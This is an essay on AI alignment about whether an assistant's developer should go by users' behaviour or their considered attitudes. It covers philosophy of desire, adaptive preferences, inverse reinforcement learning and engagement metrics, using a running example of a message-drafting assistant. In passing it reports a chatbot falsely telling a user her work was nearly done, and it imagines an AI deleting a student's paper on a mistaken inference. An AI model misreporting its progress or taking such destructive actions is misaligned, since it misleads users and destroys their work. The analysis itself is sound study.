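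Most participants said AI had made them more capable of shaping their lives, and this mattered more to them than its mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she believed they had helped her in larger ways, including in leaving a religious cult. A medical student whose chatbot gave him a made-up figure in its investment advice said he had never expected it to be reliable.

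These users had worries too. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. A woman who credited AI with giving her time for two-hour lunches with colleagues thought it might become too convenient. But they had weighed such worries against the benefits and didn't plan to change how they used AI. Their approval is better evidence of a preference than a thumbs-up, because they gave it after months of use and after considering the drawbacks.

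The approval could still be mistaken. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may weaken abilities people will need later. People can feel more capable than they are, as the film questions showed. The researchers also chose people who used chatbots daily, which left out anyone who had tried AI and given it up. Even within this group, one woman kept getting stuck revising emails with ChatGPT and blamed herself for the wasted time. She said it led her to believe that ChatGPT's writing was much better than anything she could write.

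### Wanting someone else to decide

Sharma and colleagues raise another possibility, that the high ratings reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People hand decisions to doctors, priests and older sisters, and many are glad they did. By the researchers' definition, deferring to an AI disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values. The transcripts give this idea some support. Users asked Claude what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted its answers. Anthropic stresses that they weren't passive victims of manipulation.

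If users do want to defer, they may be getting what they prefer from flagged conversations, and an assistant that kept handing decisions back would frustrate them for an ideal of independence they don't share. But people can ask for something eagerly without wanting it for long. Flagged conversations were more common among users who seemed vulnerable, for instance because of a bereavement or a breakup. Someone in that state may want an assistant to take charge for one evening without wanting it to keep making decisions about her love life.

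A desire to defer would be robust if people still had it when they were calm, would choose it in advance, and kept it after learning how often the AI is wrong. The daily users nearly meet the last condition, at least for work and practical advice. None of these studies asked such questions of people who turn to a chatbot for moral verdicts or for words to send to a partner. "Asking individuals what they endorse" discusses how a developer could ask them, including by collecting ratings after a delay. The answers may well be mixed. On a quiet Sunday, Ana might decide that she likes help with her wording but wants the assistant to hold any message to her brother until morning.

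## What makes an attitude considered, and what authority it has

Suppose one quiet Sunday Ana tells the assistant to hold any message to her brother until morning. At midnight on Tuesday she is furious and tells it to send him one now. If the assistant waits, her considered attitude has overridden her choice, and she could fairly ask why it should. She thought harder on Sunday, but she didn't yet know what her brother would say to her on Tuesday.

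Philosophers have proposed several reasons for giving some of a person's attitudes more authority than others. If none of them holds up, a developer might as well go by what Ana does.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Many animals have desires, but Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argues that only people seem to care which desires they have. A desire to do something is a first-order desire, and a desire to have a desire is a second-order one. Second-order desires needn't affect what anyone does. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, to understand them better, without wanting to take it. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

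Frankfurt imagines three men with the same addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. Another is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. All three take the drug, so a record of their conduct would look the same.

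Ana sends drafts partly because she wants to be finished, and she could have any of the three attitudes to that desire, even though she isn't an addict and could stop tomorrow. If she wishes it influenced her less, she resembles the unwilling addict, as did the software students who were ashamed of relying on AI. If she is glad of it, she resembles the willing addict. While she merely acquiesces, she is closest to the wanton, because she has taken no view of it.

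In Frankfurt's theory, people can endorse a desire without thinking about it. Some people are kind and want to be kind without ever having given it any thought, and Ana could endorse her use of drafts in the same way. She could also form a second-order volition carelessly, since Frankfurt allows that people can be capricious and give no serious thought to what is at stake. If a film she saw on Saturday makes Ana want to be a person who writes letters, she has a second-order volition but not yet a considered attitude.

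*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) raises a more basic problem. A second-order volition is only a desire, and to add another desire to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose Ana wants to be moved by her wish to write to her mother. She might also find that second-order want sentimental and prefer to be rid of it. To settle which attitude is really hers, she would need a third-order desire, and then a fourth to back up the third.

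Frankfurt foresaw this regress. He answered that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thinks that either this is an arbitrary place to end the regress, or Frankfurt is admitting that a desire gets its authority from commitment and not from its order. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt puts more weight in his later articles on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with what she wants. This may accurately describe a mind at peace with itself, but Ana could be wholehearted about something she has misunderstood.

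Watson instead distinguishes what a person wants from what she values. Her values are the aims and principles that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they should act on. Ana would ask whether a message to her mother is worth ten minutes of her evening, and if she thinks it is, she has a reason to want to act on her desire to send it.

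Watson points out that some desires colour a person's judgment only while they last. This better explains why Ana's judgment on Sunday might have more authority than her judgment on Tuesday. At midnight she thinks her brother deserves to hear everything, but she didn't think so before the quarrel and won't on Wednesday. Her midnight judgment comes and goes with her anger, which is a reason to trust it less, whether or not her Sunday self is in any sense higher.

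But Watson's distinction can also count against what Ana says on reflection. He describes a person who sees nothing wrong with moving away from his family but feels guilty at the thought of it, only because of how he was raised. Such feelings are easy to mistake for values because people express them in moral language. When Ana says she would rather write to her family herself, she may be reporting a judgment or just a feeling from her upbringing.

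### What a fully informed Ana would want

Neither account requires Ana to know much. She could endorse the drafts wholeheartedly and value the time they save while wrongly believing that her mother can't tell who wrote them. Other philosophers therefore give authority to what a person would want if she were better informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

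*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows how full-information theories of well-being add conditions to the simple view that whatever a person desires is good for her. On that view, a drug is good for someone who wants it and hasn't heard of its long-term effects, so the theories instead use the desires she would have if she were informed. Because she might not understand the information, they add the ability to understand it. They then add experience of the lives open to her, since some facts can be appreciated only through experience, and enough rationality to draw the right conclusions.

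By then the informed person may have little in common with the real one. Shemmer's example is a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's wish for a hard mathematical problem doesn't show that such a problem would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton avoided this difficulty in 1986. On his account, what is good for Ana is what a fully informed and rational Ana, considering the real Ana's situation, would want the real Ana to want. The informed Ana might love writing letters and still want the real Ana, who works nights, to want drafts written for her.

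David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that such an adviser could exist. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. His argument, which the writer Gwern sets out in *Against utilitarianism*, concerns how the adviser would learn what each possible life is like. If she lives them one after another, her memories of the earlier lives change how the later ones feel. An Ana who has spent forty years sending drafts doesn't experience a life of letter-writing the way someone who had known nothing else would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach a different verdict in each, and something still has to combine those verdicts.

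Rosati's version concerns character. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work, tasting liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person so much that she can no longer judge the peach. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity is different, because only a certain kind of person can fully appreciate either. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin doesn't think this amounts to a proof, since Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

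Rosati also asks why the real person should care what an idealized self would want. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would like her to. Railton's change of question helps here only if the adviser wishes the real person well. Shemmer gives the example of a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but wants this for his own benefit. A theory could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

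Shemmer suggests a more modest requirement. The real person must in principle be able to accept the advice for good reasons, or someone she reasonably trusts must be able to see why it is justified. In his example, a person's informed self has converted to a religion, which the facts allowed but didn't require. The real person would have no good reason to convert just because that self wanted her to. Shemmer doubts that even the best version of Railton's theory captures what people mean by well-being, but his requirement is useful without the theory. If an assistant holds back Ana's message on the grounds that a wiser Ana would want it to, the assistant's maker should be able to give her a reason she could recognise.

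These objections are strongest against the demand for *full* information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments don't apply to theories based only on what a person would want if she knew what she is capable of knowing. Ana doesn't have to live every possible life to find out whether her mother recognises the drafts. A theory also doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. One reader of Gwern's outline compares this to the word "bald", which is usable even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. It may be unclear whether a life of letters is better for Ana than a life of drafts, but still clear that she shouldn't send her brother a list of his faults at midnight.

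David Enoch raised a different difficulty in 2005, quoted in a comment on Gwern's outline. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, checking would be pointless. Likewise, if Ana's desires *make* things good for her, it's unclear why they should need correcting. Informing her before consulting her desires makes sense if they are evidence of something else, such as what would go well for her. A developer who corrects people's preferences before acting on them has therefore partly conceded that premise 3 of the argument from adoption is wrong, and that preferences aren't what AI should ultimately serve.

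### Liking what one first put up with

Information doesn't help much if a person's wants have already shrunk to fit her situation. Jon Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A person forms these preferences without noticing, and they spare her frustration. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, which many moral traditions recommend.

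Suppose everyone in Ana's family starts using an AI assistant to answer messages. When she sends a long message, she gets a cheerful paragraph within seconds, written by the assistant. A year later she says that long messages were always a bit much. She might have learned something about her family, or she might have stopped valuing what she could no longer have, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them.

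Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from learned ones by asking what would happen if the old options came back. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the situation does, while someone who has learned from experience knows both alternatives and keeps her new view. So if Ana's brother began writing real letters again and she wanted to answer in kind, her indifference was probably adaptation. The test can miss cases, though. After several years of using drafts, Ana may find writing harder than she used to, so her brother's letters would restore only part of what she had. She would need some practice before her response was good evidence either way.

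What changed her mind also matters. If Ana can name something she found out, such as that her mother would rather have four short messages a week than one long one, her new liking looks like learning. If the drafts just kept appearing until she stopped minding, it looks like adaptation, though she may have done some of each.

The most serious cases come from outside software. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman in southern India who carried bricks at a kiln for years. She earned less than the men and had no prospect of promotion, but regarded this as simply how things were. Nussbaum concludes that contentment is a poor measure of how well people live. She would judge a society by whether it gives everyone certain central capabilities, such as bodily health and the ability to plan one's own life, even if people have learned to settle for less.

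Serene Khader is more cautious about concluding that such people don't know what they want. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that many of them are making sensible trade-offs among bad options and are still capable of choosing. She reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up if conditions improved and she had a chance to examine her preferences. On her view, suspecting an adaptive preference is a reason to talk to the person and improve her options, not to overrule her.

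Ana's liking for drafts hardly qualifies by that standard, because she isn't deprived and a person can flourish without writing letters. Khader's advice still applies to her, because the assistant's maker can restore the option she lost more easily than it can find out whether she has adapted to losing it.

### When use changes what the user values

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. The resulting changes of mind are neither only learning nor sour grapes. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience can go by her current preferences, which may not last, or defer to those of a future self she can't yet imagine.

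Using an assistant that drafts messages is a much smaller change than having a child, but ten years of it could still alter what Ana values. Suppose she comes to value quick contact and care less about finding her own words, and ends up approving of the drafts. Suppose also that ten years of writing her own messages would have made her prize her own words, and she would have approved of that. She would be glad of either course after taking it, so her later approval can't settle which was better. Yet a formula that scores a life by how far the person supports it at the end would depend on that approval. It would also reward an assistant for making its user easier to please.

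Richard Pettigrew's answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is to give some weight to each of the selves involved. Suppose Ana today rates ten years of drafts at 5 out of 10 and ten years of writing at 7. After ten years of drafts she would rate them at 8, and after ten years of writing she would rate those at 7. If w is the weight on today's ratings, the totals are:

drafts: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

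writing: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

Writing scores higher overall if today's ratings get more than a third of the weight. The calculation assumes that a 7 means the same to both Anas, which is doubtful. We also can't tell the right weight from her record of use.

How the change came about probably matters more than which Ana comes first. People take up the violin knowing that it will change their tastes, and nobody thinks their younger selves have a complaint. The later Ana has a good claim if the earlier one could roughly foresee the change and could have reversed it. The later Ana also has to live with the result. Her claim is weaker if the change happened unnoticed through a default that a company set to increase use, because the company then partly caused her approval.

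### The case against giving reflection priority

All these accounts assume that a person who reflects gets closer to what she really wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that she may have no such underlying preferences. They criticize economists who accept that people's choices depend on irrelevant details, treat this as error, and try to work out what people would choose without it. Infante and colleagues think this approach pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence that people's choices are flawed in this way, but none that there is a rational agent underneath.

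The slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists contrast with quick intuition cannot fill this role either. It seems to have evolved later, to support older processes that could already make decisions, so there is no particular reason to expect it to contain a complete and orderly set of preferences of its own.

In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

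Infante and colleagues take the point further with Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, and a perfect memory of everything ever published. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how pleasant the cake would be, but those facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does. The question of what Ana would choose between a draft and her own message if she reasoned perfectly may then have no answer either.

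Reflection can even create the preference it seems to uncover. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose first between these two gambles:

- $500,000 for certain
- a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000, and a 1% chance of nothing

They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many take the certain money first and go for the larger prize second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules this out. It values a gamble by multiplying the value u of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies:

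u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000)

Subtracting 0.89 u(500,000) from both sides gives:

0.11 u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000)

So a consistent person would take the 11% chance in the second choice. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, had made the inconsistent choices himself. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice, and changed his second answer, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't dispute this, but they see no reason to think that his reasoning led to the one right answer. Different reasoning might have led him to keep his second answer and change his first.

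Ana's conclusion could also depend on where her reflection starts. She may decide in favour of drafts if someone first asks her to add up the minutes she saves, but against them if she begins by rereading her mother's old letters. A quiet Sunday is a particular setting, just as a tired Wednesday is, and it brings its own pressures, including the wish to look good. Ana can easily tell an interviewer that she would rather write to her family herself, which is what a daughter is supposed to say. She may want to look good to herself too, though how she spends her evenings is at least harder to fake than what she says or thinks about them.

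Another concern is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The child isn't making a mistake, because chocolate really is nice, and the parent overrules the child openly. Someone who says that an adult's choices are mistaken by that adult's own standards is also overruling her, but can present this as help. Thoma (2020) notes that economists have traditionally relied on people's choices partly out of humility about what is in other people's interests. A company that holds back Ana's message in the name of her better self has given up that humility, and it may have its own reasons for wanting her better self to hold certain opinions.

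### Discarding only the mistakes

The critics accept that some choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues agree that a household that wants cheap electricity makes a mistake if it picks the more expensive of two tariffs for an identical supply, because the price gives an independent standard. Choices based on false beliefs about checkable facts are similar. If Ana sends drafts only because she wrongly thinks her mother can't tell, we can call that an error without supposing that she has a perfect reasoner inside her.

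Hausman, whose views on preference Infante and colleagues also criticised, replied that ordinary evidence can show more than this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman gives the example of a woman who cares about her health, binges on sugar and regrets it straight afterwards. We can tell that she would rather not binge without supposing that she has an inner agent. The example works because her concern, her knowledge and her regret all support the same conclusion, whereas Ana's attitudes to drafts may conflict.

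For such cases, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose keeping choices as the evidence and discarding only the suspect ones, an approach Infante and colleagues also describe. An observer first separates the options from the conditions of choice, meaning features of the situation that may affect behaviour but shouldn't matter to the evaluation. If a person picks one option over another under all conditions, the observer respects that. If her choices vary, the observer discards those she made under conditions that impaired her ability to take in information or to do what she intended. If the remaining choices still conflict, the observer reaches no verdict.

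Applied to three kinds of message that Ana sends, the method might give these results:

| Message | Empty box, awake | Draft in the box, awake | Draft in the box, half asleep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train times | Asks for a draft | Sends the draft | Sends the draft | Prefers drafts |
| Condolences | Writes | Writes | Sends the draft | Prefers writing, once the half-asleep choice is discarded |
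| Family news | Writes | Sends the draft | Sends the draft | No verdict |

For train times and condolences, the developer has learned what Ana prefers without reconstructing an ideal version of her. In the last row she acquiesces, and the method rightly yields no conclusion about what she wants there. The method depends on the observer's judgment about which conditions impair people and which are irrelevant. If Ana thinks a draft in the box means her brother set it up and would be hurt if she ignored it, the two designs offer her different options after all. A company might also be quicker to judge people impaired when they refuse than when they buy.

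The charge of paternalism is weaker when Ana has expressed the considered attitude herself. When the assistant holds her message on Tuesday, it is following an instruction she gave on Sunday, rather than an outsider's guess about what she would want on reflection. She may still resent it at midnight. Its maker can reduce that problem by having it remind her what she decided and why, and then let her send the message anyway. Hausman similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their decisions, from methods that exploit flaws in how they decide.

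Robert Sugden, one of the critics, would go further in respecting the choices people actually make. He notes that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to honour them. Wanting this is reasonable in a cafeteria, but it is less clear that Ana would want it when a product's maker designs the context and earns money from what she chooses.

### When reflection favours convenience

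People sometimes still prefer convenience to effort after thinking it over. Suppose Ana sends 30 messages a week, and 26 of them are about trains, dinners and who has the spare key. At four minutes each, writing those 26 takes 104 minutes. She might think about this carefully and conclude that she would rather spend the time on the phone to her mother. Her considered attitude would then agree with her behaviour for those 26 messages, and the argument from adoption would be right about them.

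Wanting an easy life isn't a lower sort of motive that reflection has to overcome. Watson points out that people value dining partly because they get hungry, and that most would feel a loss if tasteless capsules removed the need to eat. Rest and idleness can be worth having in the same way. Ana may simply like having nothing to do at nine in the evening.

Reflection takes effort too. If she weighed each message about the spare key, she would lose most of the effort the assistant saves her, which is a good reason to delegate such messages and stop thinking about them. So if a researcher finds that people who reflect nearly always turn against convenience, the questions may have been leading.

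### What an attitude needs to count against behaviour

A reasonable standard can draw on these accounts without deciding which is correct. A person's considered attitude should count as evidence against what her behavior suggests she wants if the attitude is informed, stable, and her own, and she holds it with the trade-offs in mind.

To be informed, Ana needs the few facts that might change her mind, such as whether her mother notices the drafts and how earlier midnight messages turned out. Sobel and Rosati give good reasons not to require that she know everything. The facts must also be relevant to the choice at hand. If her brother calls on Tuesday night to say he is in hospital, her Sunday instruction to hold messages doesn't cover that, and an assistant that followed it would be acting on an attitude she no longer has.

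Stability guards against the effects of setting. If Ana reaches the same view whether she starts from the minutes or the letters, and on a working evening as well as a Sunday, it probably doesn't depend on how someone put the question. The view needn't be permanent, and one she revises after learning something is better considered than one she keeps only because she never checks it.

Whether an attitude is her own is harder to establish, since everyone gets their values from somewhere. A workable sign is that she can give reasons for it that she still accepts after considering where it came from. If her guilt about drafts fades once she realises it comes from an aunt who disapproved of telephones, the guilt was a poor guide to what she wants. The same check applies to enthusiasm she picked up from the company's advertising, and to a liking that would vanish if her old options returned.

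People are least likely to state a view just for show when they consider the time and effort it would take to act on it. Ana should judge whether to write to her family herself knowing that each message takes four minutes and that she is often tired. If she still wants to, and would accept a setting that leaves the box empty on weekdays, her view deserves far more weight than the remark she made when someone asked. "Asking individuals what they endorse" covers procedures for checking this.

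Few people will have a considered attitude towards most of the AI they use. When they don't, a developer has no such attitude to weigh against their behaviour, and should be slow to attribute one to them.

Philosophers would still disagree about how much authority an attitude has, even if it met the whole standard. For Brandt and Railton, what a suitably informed person would want determines what is good for her, whereas Enoch's argument suggests that it could at most be evidence of what is good for her. Nussbaum would sometimes judge a life from outside, even against the settled view of the person living it, while Sugden would rather respect people's choices than inquire into what lies behind them. The standard also gives no way to choose between two conflicting attitudes that both meet it. At thirty, Ana might want to keep writing to her mother herself, and at forty, well informed and settled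 in her view, she might be glad that she stopped.

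## Learning values from what people do

Developers usually have only a record of what people did, not their considered attitudes. Ana's assistant keeps a long log of the drafts she sent and the ones she replaced, and its developer would like to use the log to infer what she wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard machine learning method for inferring values from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. For Ana, that means finding scores for "draft" and "own message" that would explain her log.

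### Choices with random mistakes

People don't always choose what they like best, so most methods assume only that they choose better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option depends on its utility, a number for how much the person wants it:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, someone with a β of zero chooses at random, and someone with a very large β almost always chooses the best option. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the same one that relates raters' choices to a preference model's scores.

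Suppose β is 1 and Ana sends 80% of the drafts she finds in her message box. She sends four drafts for every one she replaces, so the draft's utility exceeds that of her own message by the natural logarithm of 4:

ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

But replacing a draft takes effort. If that effort costs her 2 units, the 1.39 includes it, and the gap without it is:

1.39 − 2 = −0.61

She now seems to prefer her own messages. Both readings fit the log equally well, but the developer can separate them by reversing the default, so that the box starts empty and requesting a draft costs the 2 units instead. If defaults don't affect Ana, she will still use drafts 80% of the time. If overriding a default costs her 2, the gap becomes −0.61 − 2 = −2.61, and she will use them about 7% of the time:

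1 / (1 + e^2.61) ≈ 0.07

The developer doesn't need to know β for this test. Let g be the gap without effort and c the effort of overriding a default. The logarithm of the odds that Ana uses a draft is β(g + c) when the draft is already there and β(g − c) when the box is empty. The average of the two is βg, which has the same sign as g. A developer who relied on the original log and guessed β wrongly could get the sign wrong. If β were 0.5, an acceptance rate of 80% would imply a total gap of 2.77, and subtracting 2 for effort would leave 0.77 in the draft's favour. The test assumes that requesting a draft takes exactly as much effort as replacing one.

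Suppose the result is 7%. The developer has learned that effort strongly affects what Ana does, but no further data can show whether to subtract that effort when working out what she wants. That depends on a value judgment about which question to answer. The effort counts if the question is what suits her best given the message box she has, because she has to make it, but not if the question is which message she thinks is better.

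The judgment is easy in some cases. It makes sense to subtract the trouble of deleting a draft, which exists only because a designer put the draft there, but to leave in the four minutes it takes to write a message, since that time is part of what Ana is weighing. The dread she feels when she has to find words for a bereaved aunt is harder to classify. She might see it as an obstacle to doing what she wants, or as a good reason to get help.

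### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could accurately predict her smoking and still be wrong about what she values.

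They therefore built a model that allows for false beliefs and for the kind of impatience that makes Ana plan on Sunday to write and then send the draft on Wednesday. They model this impatience as hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value, so $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, an imaginary person eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that doesn't account for this kind of impatience infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because someone who prefers the café but gives in to doughnuts only when she is close to them could produce the same record. That probability is only slightly better than even odds, which seems right given three meals.

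Her route can also help show what she wanted. If she sets out along the shortest path to the café and turns off when she reaches the doughnut shop, she probably wanted the café when she left home. When Evans and colleagues showed 120 people walks like this, along with earlier trips on which the walker had favoured the café, people rated temptation as the best explanation. Ana's log might contain similar evidence if it records her edits as well as the messages she sends. If she often deletes a draft, types "Dear Mum", stops, and brings the draft back, she seems to have wanted to write.

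A developer who assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one who assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student starts a month early, expecting to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI system that attributed this behaviour to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

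### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a computer cannot learn both people's wants and their biases from the same data without further assumptions.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour π is then p(R). An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. But for any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore R and output π. Ana's log is therefore compatible with each of these descriptions:

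- She wants nothing, and sends drafts by reflex.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- At every moment she wants the opposite of what she does, and always makes the worst choice available.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what Ana would do in every situation, including how she would respond to an empty message box.

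Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence, doesn't work here either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The three odd descriptions of Ana are among the simplest, since they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. A sensible description probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify each of her biases and how strong it is in each setting. They argue for this last step but don't prove it. They do show that reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible description gives a description with the opposite wants that is about as simple.

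Learning values from behavior therefore requires assumptions about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People judge each other's wants every day and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions.

Developers need common sense to rule out the idea that Ana wants the opposite of everything she does, because the log is consistent with it. The theorem matters in practice because the log also can't settle closer cases, where common sense helps less. When Ana sends a draft at midnight on a Wednesday, one developer may think she is tired and sensibly saving her energy, while another may see a lapse, even if they agree about everything she has ever done.

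### Adding assumptions and better evidence

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn a person's biases under modest assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version they also assumed that she plans fairly well, and in another that researchers already know what she wants in some of the tasks. In their tests, simulated agents with built-in biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, moved around small grids.

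The results were mixed. Learning the agents' bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network that learned how the agents planned was imprecise, and its errors outweighed the benefit. Better networks could reduce those errors, though developers would still need the assumptions.

Knowing what someone wants in a few tasks could help a developer interpret what they do in others. Ana, for example, doesn't want to tell her mother the wrong train time. If she sends half of the drafts that contain a wrong time, the developer learns how little she checks and can treat her acceptance of other drafts as weaker evidence of what she wants. But she may read condolences more carefully than train times, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

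Some choices also reveal more than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who have to choose between two actions without knowing which is right, and whose choices show how they weigh one kind of mistake against another. Suppose Ana rewrites a draft to her aunt whenever she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it would hurt her. At exactly 20%, she is indifferent between the two risks:

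0.20 × (badness of hurting her aunt) = 0.80 × (badness of rewriting for nothing)

She therefore considers hurting her aunt four times as bad as rewriting a message unnecessarily. If she were always sure about each draft, her choices wouldn't reveal this ratio. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can identify such a trade-off even when the person doesn't decide optimally. The conditions are still necessary because of the theorem about planners and rewards.

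A known bias can even help an observer learn what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two prizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whichever prize she prefers, so her choice doesn't show which one she wants more. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she prefers, so an observer who knows about her bias can learn her preference from her mistake.

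### When longer use leaves people worse off

Engagement, such as the time people spend on a product, is a common proxy for what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when an online platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

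Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The user looks at a series of items, such as videos. After each one, there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries straight on to the next. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stop. After each item, there is a probability q that the thoughtful side still wants more. While it does, an item is worth v to the user on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. On average:

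session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items she wanted, and the part with p covers those she watched after she had had enough. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Average length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
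| Somewhat compulsive | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 items | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |

The platform sees sessions double in length whether it makes its content more interesting or much more compulsive. The more interesting content makes users twice as well off, while the more compulsive content leaves them gaining nothing from visiting. If the content becomes any more compulsive, a visit becomes a net loss, and the user suddenly quits because their thoughtful side decides whether to visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only how compulsive its content is, maximizing session length always leaves users with a net value of zero.

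Content that people find hard to put down is often good. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. Net value rises from 5 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5. But the platform gets its longest sessions when p is about 0.9, where net value is again zero. Engagement can stop being a good guide after a certain point, and the platform can't tell from session length when that happens.

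If the model is right, the maker of Ana's assistant would learn more from whether she chooses to open it after a break than from how many drafts she sends once she is using it. Even choosing to open it shows only that she expects a visit to be better than nothing. The model also rests on a normative assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that the thoughtful side's preferences are the user's real ones. Infante and colleagues, who doubt that people contain an inner rational agent, would probably object to it.

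### When the system changes the person

In all these methods, Ana's wants stay the same while somebody tries to discover them, but her assistant can also change her. Suppose that after a year of sending its drafts, she is out of practice and finds writing her own messages 1 unit harder. The gap in the draft's favour grows from 1.39 to 2.39, and her acceptance rate rises from 80% to 92%. It would have risen by the same amount if the drafts had become 1 unit better instead. A training process that rewards acceptance would reinforce either change, even if nobody at the company wanted her to find writing harder.

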